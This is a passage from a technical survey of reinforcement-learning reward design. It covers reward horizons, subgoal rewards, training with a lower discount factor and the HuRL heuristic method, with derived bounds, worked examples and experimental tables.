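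For each state in the critical region, consider a local problem: start there, act for h steps and ignore everything afterwards. A task has reward horizon h if it meets two conditions. First, the best policy for each local problem must begin with the action that is best in the whole task, up to an accepted chance of error. Second, a learner must be able to find that policy with a reasonable amount of experience. Laud and DeJong express the second condition through the variance-mean ratio,

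$$\text{vmr} = \frac{\sqrt{\sigma_*^2+\sigma_c^2}}{\mu_*-\mu_c},$$

where μ\* and σ\* are the mean and standard deviation of the best policy's return over the h steps, and μ_c and σ_c are those of a competitor. The ratio has to stay below some bound for every competitor in every local problem.

To pick the better of two policies with 95% probability, a learner has to run each about 2.7 × vmr² times, where vmr² is the sum of the variances of the two policies' returns divided by the square of the difference between their means. If both returns have a standard deviation of 1 and the means differ by 1, six runs of each policy are enough. If the means differ by 0.1, the learner needs about 540 runs of each.

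The second condition is too strict because a competing action with the same mean return makes the ratio infinite, even if choosing it would do no harm. Laud (2004) therefore dropped the ratio in *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. The revised definition requires that, with high probability, an action within ε of the best over h steps is also within 2ε of the best over the whole task.

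A short horizon doesn't help if the learner solves the wrong task. Laud points out that a huge reward for an arbitrary action also gives a horizon of 1. The locally best action in the shaped task must also be near-optimal in the original task. Shaping with V\* as the potential meets this requirement with a horizon of 1.

The potential-based lock also has a reward horizon of 1, although the returns from random play there give almost no information about the first choice. The reward horizon counts only the rewards within the h steps, whereas those returns run to the end of the episode, by which time the shaping rewards have cancelled.

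### Learning one state at a time

Laud and DeJong designed the HORIZON_LEARN algorithm to exploit a short horizon. It takes the horizon h as an input and treats every state as unknown at first. In an unknown state, it picks an h-step policy that it hasn't yet run often enough from there, follows it and records the return. Once it has run every h-step policy often enough from that state, it marks the state as known and from then on always takes the first action of the policy with the highest average return. As a result, it reaches the later states on the good path more often. It stops after enough consecutive episodes in which it meets only known states.

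In the dense lock, h is 1 and the rewards have no noise. The learner needs two tries in each of the 20 states on the right path. A wrong try takes it off the path for the rest of the episode, so all 20 states are known after at most 21 episodes. The limit is still 21 episodes when every partial code is its own state, a case where the guarantees for UCBVI were useless.

In the sparse lock, h is 20. The learner has to try all 2²⁰ codes from the first state, 2¹⁹ from the second, and so on, for a total of about 2.1 million episodes. Random play takes about half as many on average, and a systematic learner needs at most 78.

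The learner also needs the right h. With h = 5 in the sparse lock, every five-step policy from the first state returns zero, so the learner makes an arbitrary first choice and never reconsiders it. Laud suggests trying h = 1, 2, 3 and so on, which multiplies the bound on the number of episodes by at most the true horizon. The learner then needs an outside test of whether the resulting policy is good enough. Such a test is easy for a lock but may not be for a task whose best return is unknown.

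### What the bound depends on

Let N be the number of visits after which a state becomes known. If there are m policies to compare, each needs on the order of vmr²·ln(m/δ) runs, where δ is the accepted probability of error, so N is about m times that. Laud and DeJong bound the total number of episodes by an expression of order

$$\frac{|CR|}{p}\,N\,\ln\frac{|CR|}{\delta} \;+\; \frac{M}{\alpha}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}.$$

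Here |CR| is the size of the critical region, p is the probability that an episode reaches that region's least likely state, M is the length of the final series of episodes, and α is the probability that a given attempt at such a series succeeds. S doesn't appear, so a larger task is no harder if its critical region, horizon and other parameters stay the same.

The bound usually grows faster with the size of the critical region than its nearly linear form suggests, because p tends to shrink as the region grows. An episode visits at most T states. If T = 20 and the region has 2,000 states, the learner visits an average state in at most 1% of episodes, and the least likely state no more often than that. So 1/p is at least |CR|/T, and the first term grows at least as fast as |CR|²/T. Without randomness this doesn't matter, because the learner passes through every state of the region in each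 episode once it has learned the path.

In principle the learner can ignore unlikely states, since it only has to complete the final series. But with T = 20 and rewards between −1 and 1, confirming with 95% confidence that a policy's return is within 1 of the best takes more than 6,000 consecutive episodes. To complete the series half the time, the learner must meet an unknown state in no more than about one episode in 9,000. The series is this long because its length is based on a worst-case limit on how much returns can vary, although the optimal policy's return in the dense lock doesn't vary at all.

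### Counting the policies

The number of policies m dominates the bound. Let k be the largest number of states that one action can lead to. Laud and DeJong calculate m as k^{h−1}A^h, reasoning that the learner has A options at the start and k·A combinations of outcome and action at each later step.

This formula counts the possible sequences of actions and outcomes, but a policy has to specify an action for every outcome that might occur. With k = 2, A = 2 and h = 3, a policy specifies one action for the start, two for the possible states after the first outcome and four for those after the second. Each of these seven actions has two options, so there are 2⁷ = 128 policies, while the formula gives 32. In general, if every outcome leads to a different state, there are $A^{(k^h-1)/(k-1)}$ policies.

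| Horizon h (k = 2, A = 2) | Laud and DeJong's count | Number of policies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 32 | 128 |
| 4 | 128 | 32,768 |
| 5 | 512 | 2,147,483,648 |

If k = 1, both counts are A^h and the bound holds as stated. In a task with randomness, HORIZON_LEARN runs every policy separately, so the number of runs can be doubly exponential in the horizon, and the proof doesn't establish the claimed exponential bound. Laud's thesis uses the same count.

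The learner can avoid most of this growth by using each run to evaluate many policies. If it takes random actions for h steps, the run is a fair sample for every policy that would have taken the same actions in the states the learner met. Each policy matches a fraction A^{−h} of these runs, and the number of matching runs it needs grows only with the logarithm of m. The total therefore grows as A^h·ln m, which is again a single exponential in h. For h = 5 in the table, that is 32 × 21.5, or about 700 runs, times a factor for noise and the required certainty, rather than two billion.

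Laud mentions another way a learner might reduce the number of samples it needs. On a grid, an agent can reach only 2h² + 2h + 1 cells within h steps, or 61 cells for h = 5. A learner that records where its actions lead could then need a number of samples only polynomial in h, although deciding when a state is known would become more complicated.

### A walking robot and a large grid

To test whether a shorter horizon also helps an ordinary learner, Laud and DeJong used ε-greedy Q-learning to train a simulated two-legged walker to go as far as possible in a fixed time, about 30 actions per episode. They varied how often the learner received a shaping reward that had worked well in their earlier experiments. In one condition, it received the reward after every action. In others, it got nothing for four or fourteen actions and then the average shaping reward for the whole interval. The table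 gives the first episode at which the average distance over ten runs reached 11 metres.

| Shaping reward | Episodes until 11 m |
|---|---|
| After every action | 1,400 |
| After every 5th action | 2,700 |
| After every 15th action | 4,500 |
| None | 7,000 |

Learning was slower with longer delays, as the theory predicts, but the slowdown was far from exponential. When the interval was 15 times as long, learning took about 3.2 times as many episodes. Q-learning doesn't run every h-step policy from every state, so the exponential bound is a poor guide to how fast it learns.

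Delay may not be the only cause of the slower learning, because the shaping reward also became smaller. The learner received the average for each interval, not the sum, so the total shaping reward per episode fell to about a fifth with intervals of five actions and to a fifteenth with intervals of 15. Laud and DeJong assume that the interval corresponds to the reward horizon because the shaping reward worked well, but they didn't measure the horizon itself.

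In the thesis, Laud controlled the horizon more directly. An agent had to cross a 100×100 grid between opposite corners, with a reward of −1 per step, a large reward at the goal and some randomness in its moves. Laud split the grid into bands by distance from the start. Cells a multiple of h steps away had a potential of V\*, and all other cells in a band had the lowest V\* in that band. The agent therefore had to take at least h steps from the start to receive accurate feedback.

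In tests with 100 runs of ε-greedy Q-learning per setting, each increase in the reward horizon h from 1 to 10 slowed learning. The trend mostly continued up to the longest possible horizon of 198, but the learning curves for horizons of 100, 125 and 150 crossed. Laud attributes this to the reward for reaching the end of the first band, which grows quickly beyond a horizon of about 100. A larger reward can thus partly offset a longer delay, but the reward horizon measures only the delay.

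By Wiewiora's equivalence, changing the horizon here was the same as changing the learner's starting estimates.

### Subgoals on a single path

In a task with clear stages, a designer can shorten the horizon by rewarding each stage. Zhai, Baek and colleagues (2021), in *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning*, calculated how much such rewards reduce the computation needed for planning. They consider tasks without randomness, with a reward of B at the goal and B_I at each subgoal, and count how many rounds of value iteration, starting from values of zero, it takes before the policy that always takes the highest-valued action reaches the goal.

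The subgoals are one-way, meaning the agent can reach each at most once per episode. For example, a subgoal might be picking up a key that the agent can't drop. In the single-path setting, every route to the goal passes through all the subgoals in the same order.

When the only reward is at the goal, each round of updates spreads value back by one step, so the number of rounds needed is the distance from the start to the goal. When subgoals are also rewarded, the number of rounds needed is only the longest distance between two consecutive rewards. The resulting policy takes the shortest path in both cases.

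One example is the 20-step chain in which a wrong move sends the learner back to the start. The goal gives a reward of 1, and we add one-time rewards of 1 after 5, 10 and 15 steps. The state also records which rewards the learner has collected. Positions are numbered from 0 at the start, and the table shows which positions on the path to the goal have a positive value after each round.

| Rounds | Reward only at the goal | With subgoals |
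|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 4, 9, 14, 19 |
| 2 | 18–19 | 3–4, 8–9, 13–14, 18–19 |
| 5 | 15–19 | all |
| 20 | all | all |

With γ = 0.9, the start has a value of 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, after five rounds. By then the learner moves right everywhere on the path. The subgoal rewards cut the number of rounds from 20 to 5.

The reward horizon also falls from 20 to 5. HORIZON_LEARN then tries at most 2⁵ = 32 policies in each of 20 states, or at most 640 runs, compared with about 2.1 million without subgoals.

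The two calculations differ so much because value iteration works on a known task, without exploring. The saving that Zhai and colleagues prove is therefore in computation. For an ε-greedy learner that still has to find the rewards, a better guide is the breadcrumb results of Dann and colleagues, in which the distance between rewards appears in the exponent.

### Subgoals on several paths

Games such as *Pacman* or *StarCraft II* offer many routes to victory. In the multi-path setting of Zhai and colleagues, every route passes at least some number of subgoals, but different routes can pass different ones. Let ℓ be the smallest distance between two subgoals, or between a subgoal and the goal. Their first theorem concerns states from which the agent can't reach the goal without passing a subgoal. After as many rounds as there are steps to the nearest subgoal, the agent heads for that subgoal,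 provided that

$$\gamma+\gamma^{\ell}\le 1 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{B}{B_I} < \frac{1}{1-\gamma^{\ell}}.$$

Without such a condition, several subgoals close together on another route could be worth more than the nearest subgoal. A very large reward at the goal could also lead the agent to bypass that subgoal.

For γ + γ^ℓ > 1, the theorem instead allows ratios B/B_I between 1/(1−γ^ℓ) and (1−γ)/γ^{1+ℓ}. But under that condition the lower bound exceeds the upper bound, so no ratio qualifies. The proof steps for this range work when γ + γ^ℓ < 1, so the range probably belongs to that case. This would extend the permitted rewards, but the theorem would still cover only tasks with widely spaced subgoals or heavy discounting. Subgoals must be at least 22 steps apart when γ = 0.9, and at least 459 when γ = 0.99.

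A second theorem covers states from which the agent can go straight to the goal. The agent does so if the goal isn't much farther away than the nearest subgoal. With γ = 0.9, ℓ = 5 and a goal reward five times the subgoal reward, the theorem allows the goal to be up to two steps farther. Making the goal reward 500 times the subgoal reward extends this only to three steps.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and subgoal rewards also helped in experiments that don't meet them. Zhai and colleagues trained Q-learning agents in two small grid worlds, with 100 separate runs for each condition. In a 7×7 maze with a single path, all agents received 10 at the goal, and some also received rewards of 1 along the way. After 36 training episodes, all 100 agents with the extra rewards reached the goal, compared with 10 of the 100 rewarded only at the goal. In a 9×9 grid with three routes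 blocked by locked doors, the extra rewards were 2 for each key and each opened door. After 40 episodes, 90 of the 100 agents with these rewards reached the goal, compared with 3 of the 100 without them. After 160 episodes, the counts were 100 and 74.

DQN, PPO and A2C, another policy-gradient method, also learned faster with subgoal rewards in both tasks.

### Reaching the goal by a longer route

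Subgoal rewards of this kind aren't potential-based, so they can change the optimal policy. Zhai and colleagues tested this in a grid with four doors. The shortest route took 12 steps, and a 24-step route had more keys and doors. Each key and each opened door gave a reward of 2. The table shows the average number of steps after Q-learning with two rewards at the goal.

| Training episodes | Goal reward 10 | Goal reward 1,000 |
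|---|---|---|
| 50 | 96 | 84 |
| 150 | 25 | 23 |
| 750 | 23 | 19 |
| 1,550 | 23 | 13 |
| 3,150 | 24 | 12 |

After 50 episodes, only 64 and 71 of the 100 agents reached the goal, and after 150 nearly all did. But the agents with the smaller goal reward settled on the long route, where they collected six subgoal rewards worth 12 in total. With γ = 0.9, a goal reward of 10 has a discounted value of about 3.1 at the start of the short route and 0.9 at the start of the long one. The extra subgoal rewards evidently outweighed this difference of 2.2. With a goal reward of 1,000, the difference is about 225, which no combination of keys and doors can offset. Even with the larger reward, the agents needed about ten times as many episodes to find the shortest route as to reach the goal.

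A subgoal reward can do much more harm if the agent can collect it repeatedly. In an example by Zhai and colleagues, the goal gives a reward of 10, and a state that the agent can return to at every step gives 100. With γ = 0.9, staying in that state is worth 1,000, so value iteration never finds a policy that reaches the goal. A smaller subgoal reward would help, but staying would still be worth ten times that reward.

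A *Pacman* experiment shows both effects. Zhai and colleagues gave an agent a reward of 10 for winning and −10 for losing, and tested Q-learning with different extra rewards. Each entry is the percentage of 1,000 test games won.

| Extra reward | After 500 episodes | After 1,000 | After 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.6 | 96.0 |
| 1 per food pellet | 33.0 | 78.0 | 98.4 |
| 10 per food pellet | 57.8 | 93.6 | 97.9 |
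| 1 per pellet and 1 per step survived | 1.9 | 2.5 | 12.9 |

The agent can eat each pellet only once and has to eat all of them to win, so the pellet rewards sped up learning and made little difference to the final result. The survival reward is denser, but with it the agent learned to dodge the ghost instead of eating.

A designer who cares about the shortest route could instead reward subgoals through a potential. In the four-door grid, let Φ be 2 for each key collected or door opened so far, and zero at the goal. As in the potential-based lock, the last step then subtracts all the subgoal rewards, so the 12-step route stays optimal. With a goal reward of 10, the last step gives 10 − 4 = 6 on the short route, which has two subgoals, and 10 − 12 = −2 on the long route, which has six. An agent that has just taken the long route would therefore at first learn that finishing is worse than an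 untried move with an estimate of zero.

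## Training with a lower discount factor

If good choices soon lead to rewards, a learner has less need to plan far ahead. A designer can shorten its planning horizon by lowering the discount factor used in training. The evaluation discount, γ_eval, is part of the task and defines the objective, but the learner can use a smaller training discount, γ, in its calculations.

A smaller γ reduces computation. Value iteration, for example, needs about a tenth as many sweeps with γ = 0.9 as with γ = 0.99. Learners that use neural networks may also fail if γ is too high. In an experiment in *Reward Tweaking* (2020), the continuous-control algorithm TD3 no longer learned well when γ was above 0.99, even though the episodes had a limited length.

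Less obviously, a learner with little data can find a better policy for the original objective by training on a shorter-sighted one.

### When a lower discount reverses the best action

Suppose an agent can take a reward of 1 now and end the episode, or get a reward of 2 five steps later. With discount factor γ, waiting is worth 2γ⁵, which is 1.90 at γ = 0.99 and 0.66 at γ = 0.8. An agent trained with γ = 0.8 therefore takes the smaller reward, however much data it has. Waiting is better only if γ is above 0.871, or above 0.966 if the delay is 20 steps.

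Every finite MDP has a discount factor below 1 above which the optimal policies no longer change. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) calls this the Blackwell discount factor. With a perfect model, a learner loses nothing by training with any discount between the Blackwell discount and γ_eval. The Blackwell discount can be higher than γ_eval. For example, if an agent chooses between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 after 100 steps, the Blackwell discount is about 0.993, so with γ_eval = 0.99 the agent should take the reward of 1.

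Designers rarely know the Blackwell discount of their task. *On shallow planning under partial observability* (2024) points out that a few states can make it very high, and suggests studying discounts that vary between states.

A low discount factor reverses a choice only if the options differ in more than delay. In a deterministic task whose only reward is at the goal, the shortest path is optimal for every γ between 0 and 1. But a low γ can shrink the action gap so much that a little noise in the value estimates hides it. At the first position of the sparse lock, the gap is 0.135 with γ = 0.9 but only about 0.000002 with γ = 0.5. In the dense lock, the gap is 1 for every γ because each choice affects only the immediate reward.

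### The planning-loss bound

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, analysed a learner that estimates the transition probabilities from data and then computes the best policy as if its estimates were exact. The learner has n samples of each action in each state and knows the reward function, whose values lie between 0 and R_max. The planning loss is the largest difference, over all states, between the value of the optimal policy and the value of the learner's policy, both measured in the real task at γ_eval.

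The proof splits the loss into a part due to the lower discount and a part due to the inaccurate model. For any policy, the value at γ_eval exceeds the value at γ by at most

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}(\gamma_{\text{eval}}^t-\gamma^t)R_{\max} = \frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}}-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})(1-\gamma)}R_{\max}.$$

This is the bias term. The value of the learner's policy at γ_eval is at least its value at γ because rewards are nonnegative. The remaining term is the learner's loss at the lower discount γ.

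The learner chooses a wrong policy only if it overrates that policy or underrates the best one, so this remaining loss is at most twice the largest error in the value of any policy that might be optimal. An error in the predicted value one step ahead can add up over later steps to 1/(1 − γ) times its size. Each one-step prediction is an average of n samples of a quantity between 0 and R_max/(1 − γ), so its error shrinks like 1/√n. Combining these facts gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

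$$\text{loss} \le \frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}}-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})(1-\gamma)}R_{\max} + \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2SA\,|\Pi_\gamma|}{\delta}}.$$

Π_γ is the set of policies that are optimal at discount γ for at least one choice of transition probabilities, given the known rewards. The bound includes the logarithm of the set's size because the errors must be small for all these policies at once.

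Jiang and colleagues proved that Π_γ never shrinks as γ rises. If the best immediate reward in each state is unique, the set contains one policy at γ = 0. Near γ = 1, it contains at least A^{S−2} of the A^S possible policies. To show that a policy optimal at 0.9 can also be optimal at 0.99, they change the task so that the agent stays in place with probability 0.91 at each step. This slows the task down, so a learner with a discount of 0.99 ranks policies in the changed task as a learner with a discount of 0.9 did in the original. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) found that the set appears to grow gradually between the two extremes, so γ can serve as a fine control.

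The table shows the bound for a task with ten states and two actions, counting all 1,024 deterministic policies, with R_max = 1, γ_eval = 0.99 and δ = 0.05. The highest possible return is 100.

| Training discount γ | Bias term | Bound with 10,000 samples per action and state | Bound with 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98 | 98 | 98 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 95 | 91 |
| 0.95 | 80 | 101 | 82 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 522 | 52 |

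The bound in the table is lowest at γ = 0.9 with 10,000 samples and at γ = 0.99 with a million. More data therefore justifies a higher training discount, although a guarantee of losing no more than 95 out of a possible 100 is almost useless.

In simulations on 1,000 random tasks of this size, Jiang and colleagues used far less data, between 5 and 50 episodes of ten steps each. They also estimated the rewards, and they averaged the loss over all states. The best training discount rose with the amount of data, but its average stayed between 0.4 and 0.65. Choosing γ by cross-validation, in which the learner plans with part of the data and tests the policy on the rest, performed nearly as well as the best fixed γ at every amount of data.

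They found the same pattern with a planner that has a perfect simulator but can sample only some of the possible futures. An intermediate planning depth scored highest, and the best depth increased as they raised the number of samples per decision from 5,000 to 100,000.

### Why the bias term is too large

At γ = 0.9, the bias term is 100 − 10 = 90, the difference between the highest possible returns at the two discounts. It therefore covers the case in which the learner's policy earns nothing from the later rewards, which the lower discount gives less weight. If every action always gives a reward of 1, every policy is optimal and the loss is zero, but the bias term is still 90.

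Comparing the two policies directly gives a tighter limit. Let W(s) be the highest value achievable from s at the training discount γ. Compared with planning at γ_eval, the learner leaves out (γ_eval − γ)·W(s′) at each step. This matters only if the amount left out depends on the action, and two actions can differ by at most the range of W. Adding up over all steps, the loss with an accurate model is at most

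$$\frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}}-\gamma}{1-\gamma_{\text{eval}}}\left(\max_s W(s)-\min_s W(s)\right).$$

For discount factors of 0.99 and 0.9, the factor in front is 9. W lies between 0 and 10, so the worst case is again 90. But if a dense reward lets the agent earn about as much from any state within the next ten or so steps, so that W lies between 8 and 8.5, the loss is at most 4.5. Dense rewards make the true bias small if a bad move loses little reward beyond the next few steps, or if its later loss already shows up in the immediate reward, as in the dense lock. A reward at every step isn't enough, because the agent in the first example could receive a small reward for each step of waiting and still prefer the 1.

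The rewards also determine how much a lower discount simplifies the choice of policy. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and one action in each state gives an immediate reward at least 0.5 higher than any other. Future rewards can make up for this gap only if γ/(1 − γ) is at least 0.5, so below γ = 1/3 only one policy can be optimal. If the reward is instead zero in every state but one, the actions in the other states tie on immediate reward, so at least A^{S−1} policies can be optimal at any γ above zero, depending on where the actions lead. A lower discount then reduces the estimation term only through the factor 1/(1 − γ)².

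*On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* (Jiang, Singh and Tewari, 2016) identifies several other properties of the rewards and transitions that limit the loss when the model is accurate.

### An argument for sparse rewards

Earlier, Petrik and Scherrer (2008) argued in *Biasing Approximate Dynamic Programming with a Lower Discount Factor* that lowering the discount factor is most useful when rewards are sparse. They studied errors from approximating the value function, as when a program describes a *Tetris* board by a few features. Their *Tetris* program removed about 4,000 lines per game when trained with γ = 1 and a little over 20,000 with γ between 0.84 and 0.88, even though the score counts every line equally.

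They derived the same bias term and added a standard bound on the approximation error, which grows as 1/(1 − γ)³. With γ_eval = 0.9 and small approximation errors, the sum of the two is lowest at a training discount of about 0.8. But they showed that the bound is far too high for discounts close to 1, so it can't explain the whole improvement.

Their other explanation is that the program makes approximation errors at every step but receives rewards less often. A *Tetris* row has ten squares and each piece fills four, so completing a line takes 2.5 pieces on average. If rewards arrive only every 2.5 steps, the bias term for discounts of 0.99 and 0.9 falls from 90 to about 36 (ignoring a correction for the first few rewards), while approximation errors stay the same size.

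The highest possible return also falls, from 100 to 40, so the bias is still about 90% of that maximum. The argument shows that sparse rewards make the bias small relative to approximation errors, but the bias remains large relative to the return the agent can earn. The argument also applies only to rewards that arrive regularly, so it does not cover a learner in the sparse lock, which has not yet found any reward.

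### Discounting as regularization

Regularization means deliberately restricting a learner so that it doesn't fit the noise in its data. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what kind of restriction a lower discount is for temporal-difference learning. This method estimates the value V(s) of a state under a fixed policy by moving it towards r + γV(s′) after each step. The error that drives an update can be rewritten as

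$$r+\gamma V(s')-V(s) = \frac{\gamma}{\gamma_{\text{eval}}}\left[\frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}}}{\gamma}r+\gamma_{\text{eval}}V(s')-V(s)-\frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}}-\gamma}{\gamma}V(s)\right].$$

The expression in brackets is the error at the evaluation discount, with slightly larger rewards and an extra term that pulls the estimate towards zero. With an evaluation discount of 0.99 and a training discount of 0.9, the pull is 10% of the estimate. Training with a lower discount therefore has the same effect as penalizing the squared value estimates.

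The pull applies only when the learner updates a state, so it is weaker in rarely visited states and absent in states the data don't include. Amit and colleagues therefore expected a lower discount factor to help most when the data cover all states evenly, and experiments on random 4×4 grids confirmed this. A lower discount factor also helped more when there was less data and when the agent moved slowly between parts of the grid. An ordinary penalty on parameter size worked about as well.

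Amit and colleagues also trained simulated robots with TD3, using at most 200,000 steps of experience. A discount factor γ of around 0.99 worked best with all 200,000 steps, and lower values were generally better with fewer. The results varied widely between robots, and they recommend searching for the best discount factor for each task and amount of data.

### More regularization where there is more data

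Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Discount Regularization*, found a similar unevenness in learners that plan with an estimated model. Planning with a lower discount factor γ = (1 − ε)γ_eval gives the same policy as planning at γ_eval with a changed model. In the changed model, the agent at each step jumps to a random state with probability ε and otherwise follows the estimated transition probabilities, and the distribution of the jump is the same for every state and action. The jumps add the same constant to the value of every action, so they don't affect which one is best, but they reduce the weight of the next state under the estimated model from γ_eval to (1 − ε)γ_eval. For γ_eval = 0.99 and γ = 0.9, ε is 1/11.

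The jumps amount to adding invented observations to the data. To make up one eleventh of the total, their number has to be a tenth of the number of real observations:

| Real observations of an action in a state | Invented observations with a lower discount | Invented observations with a fixed prior |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10 |

A fixed prior, the usual way to add invented observations, affects estimates most where data are scarce. A lower discount factor dilutes every estimate by the same proportion, so it adds the most invented observations where data are plentiful and the learner needs them least.

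In three small tasks, Rathnam and colleagues drew the observed states and actions at random, so some appeared more often than others. A fixed prior led to better policies than a lower discount factor over a range of strengths. In a cancer simulator where the agent decides each month whether to give chemotherapy, the two methods performed about equally. There, a formula that set the strength separately for each action in each state, and weakened it as data accumulated, came close to the best result without tuning.

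The jumps have the same distribution after every action, which is a poor assumption if actions lead to very different places. In one test task, where a swimmer chooses between going left and right, a prior in which each action moves it in the intended direction did better than either the lower discount or a uniform prior.

### Replacing the missing future with a guess

A learner could also replace what the lower discount leaves out with a guess. This is the idea of HuRL, which Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021) introduced in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*. The designer supplies a heuristic h(s), a guess of V*(s), and the learner trains with the lower discount γ and the reward

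$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) + (\gamma_{\text{eval}}-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[h(s')].$$

In Q-learning, the target for an action becomes r + (γ_eval − γ)h(s′) + γ max_b Q(s′, b). The weights on the guess h(s′) and on the learner's own estimate max_b Q(s′, b) add up to γ_eval. With γ = 0, the learner picks the action with the highest reward plus discounted guess, and with γ = γ_eval it ignores the guess. HuRL usually raises γ towards γ_eval during training.

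In the example with the five-step wait, waiting was worth 0.66 at γ = 0.8. If h is only half of V* in every state, waiting is worth 1.28 in the reshaped task, so the agent correctly chooses to wait.

Potential-based shaping with h keeps the discount at γ_eval, so the learner must still estimate returns over the full horizon. Combining the shaped reward with the lower discount γ gives a task that differs from HuRL's only by another potential-based term. Cheng and colleagues prefer HuRL's reward because it keeps values in the same range as in the original task.

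### Bias and regret in HuRL

Let Ṽ* be the optimal value in the reshaped task. Cheng and colleagues prove that the loss of any policy π in the original task, from the start state s₀, is exactly the sum of a regret term and a bias term. Regret here means how far π falls short of the best policy for the reshaped task, partly at the start and partly in the states π visits, not the total reward lost during learning. The bias term is

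$$V^*(s_0)-\tilde V^*(s_0) + \frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}}-\gamma}{1-\gamma_{\text{eval}}}\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[h(s')-\tilde V^*(s')\right],$$

where the expectation is over the states that π reaches in the original task. A lower γ makes the reshaped task easier to learn, which reduces regret, but it gives the guess more weight, which can increase bias.

If h = V*, the reshaped task has the same optimal values as the original, so the bias is zero for every γ. Adding a constant to h doesn't change the bias, so the bias depends only on how h differs between states. If h is within ε of V* in every state, Cheng and colleagues bound the bias by ((1 − γ)/(1 − γ_eval))²·ε, which is 100ε for γ_eval = 0.99 and γ = 0.9. Working directly from their equation gives a tighter bound of 18ε. With ε = 0.1, the bias is then at most 1.8 out of 100.

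### Why the guess should not be too high

Suppose an agent can stay in a worthless state where h is 5, while h is 0 elsewhere. If the discount is lowered from 0.99 to 0.9, each step of staying gives an extra reward of 0.09 × 5 = 0.45, so staying forever is worth 0.45/(1 − 0.9) = 4.5 in the reshaped task. The agent stays there unless it finds something better, and more experience doesn't correct the mistake, because the guess h is part of the reward. This mistake increases the second part of the bias term, which grows when π visits states where h is higher than Ṽ*.

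If the heuristic's guess is too low in a state, the learner's own estimate can still reveal rewards beyond it. The bias then comes only from underestimates in states the optimal policy visits, so a pessimistic heuristic does little harm if it is accurate in those states.

R-MAX instead needs a potential that never underestimates V*, because it relies on the potential only until it has tried an action often enough. In HuRL, the guess of V* affects every step until γ reaches γ_eval, so overestimates do lasting damage. An exact guess of V* meets the requirements of both algorithms.

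Never overestimating V* isn't quite enough for HuRL. Suppose the agent can stand still in a state ten steps from a goal, with V* = 5, and h is 5 there but 0 everywhere else. Standing still is again worth 4.5, while the walk to the goal is worth only 1.9 at the lower discount. Cheng and colleagues therefore ask for an *improvable* heuristic. In every state, some action must satisfy

$$r(s,a)+\gamma_{\text{eval}}\,\mathbb{E}[h(s')] \ge h(s).$$

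In the example, no action meets this condition, because every neighbouring state has a guess of 0 and standing still gives only 0.99 × 5, which is less than the current guess of 5. An improvable heuristic is never higher than Ṽ*, so the second part of the bias can't be positive. The value function of any policy is improvable. So is h = 0 if rewards are never negative, but it has the full bias of simply lowering the discount factor. Methods that learn deliberately low value estimates from recorded data can also supply improvable heuristics.

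Even a bad policy's values can be a useful heuristic if they increase toward the better rewards. In a ten-state chain, the agent has to accept a penalty to reach better rewards on the right, while a small reward is nearby on the left. Halving the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.45 made the agent settle for the small reward. Using a random policy's values as the heuristic solved the problem, although the random policy earns less from the starting state than the short-sighted one. Using the short-sighted policy's values didn't, because they lead the agent left.

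### What the HuRL experiments found

Cheng and colleagues added HuRL to SAC, a widely used algorithm for continuous control, and ran each condition 30 times. In a task where a robot arm gets a reward of −1 at each step until it reaches a target, they based the heuristic on the distance to the target. SAC with HuRL learned the task quickly, while SAC without it made little progress with either the original reward or potential-based shaping.

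In four tasks with dense rewards, Cheng and colleagues learned the heuristic from recorded episodes of partly trained agents. HuRL sped up learning, though only slightly for the simulated cheetah, and the swimmer may have ended up with a worse policy. Lowering the discount without a heuristic didn't improve on SAC when both started from a policy that imitated the recordings. This doesn't show that a lower discount never helps with dense rewards, because they had already tuned SAC's discount for each task. They also tuned HuRL's schedule for γ, which gave HuRL an extra advantage.

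For the one-legged Hopper robot, the best schedule they found was nearly constant at γ = 0.95·γ_eval. For a task with γ_eval = 0.99, that would shorten the horizon 1/(1 − γ) from 100 steps to about 17. When they tried other constant ratios, performance dropped above 0.98. They attribute the faster learning to both the shorter horizon and the heuristic's guidance. The test can't separate these two effects, because raising γ both lengthens the horizon and reduces the weight of the heuristic.

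### Shorter horizons with large datasets

The bound of Jiang and colleagues implies that more data should allow a longer horizon. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) tested this kind of expectation in offline reinforcement learning, where the learner has only a fixed set of recorded experience. Even with datasets up to 1,000 times larger than usual, many existing algorithms levelled off well below the best possible performance. Several techniques for shortening the horizon improved results substantially, and a simple method called SHARSA did best. One possible reason the extra data was not enough is that a learner that builds each value estimate on later estimates can pass approximation errors back along a long chain of steps. The bound covers only errors from limited samples.

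*Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes three ways that shortening the horizon can make the optimal policy impossible to identify. It does not determine for which tasks and datasets a shorter horizon is safe.

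## Choosing the reward that makes learning fastest

So far, designers have written rewards from what they know about a task, such as the distance to the goal. They could instead search for the reward that makes a particular learner learn fastest. This search is an optimization problem with two levels:

$$\max_{R\in\mathcal R}\; J(L_n(R)).$$

On the inner level, the learner L trains on the reward R for n episodes and produces the policy L_n(R). On the outer level, the designer compares the rewards in a permitted set 𝓡 by J, the expected return of L_n(R) under the original reward.

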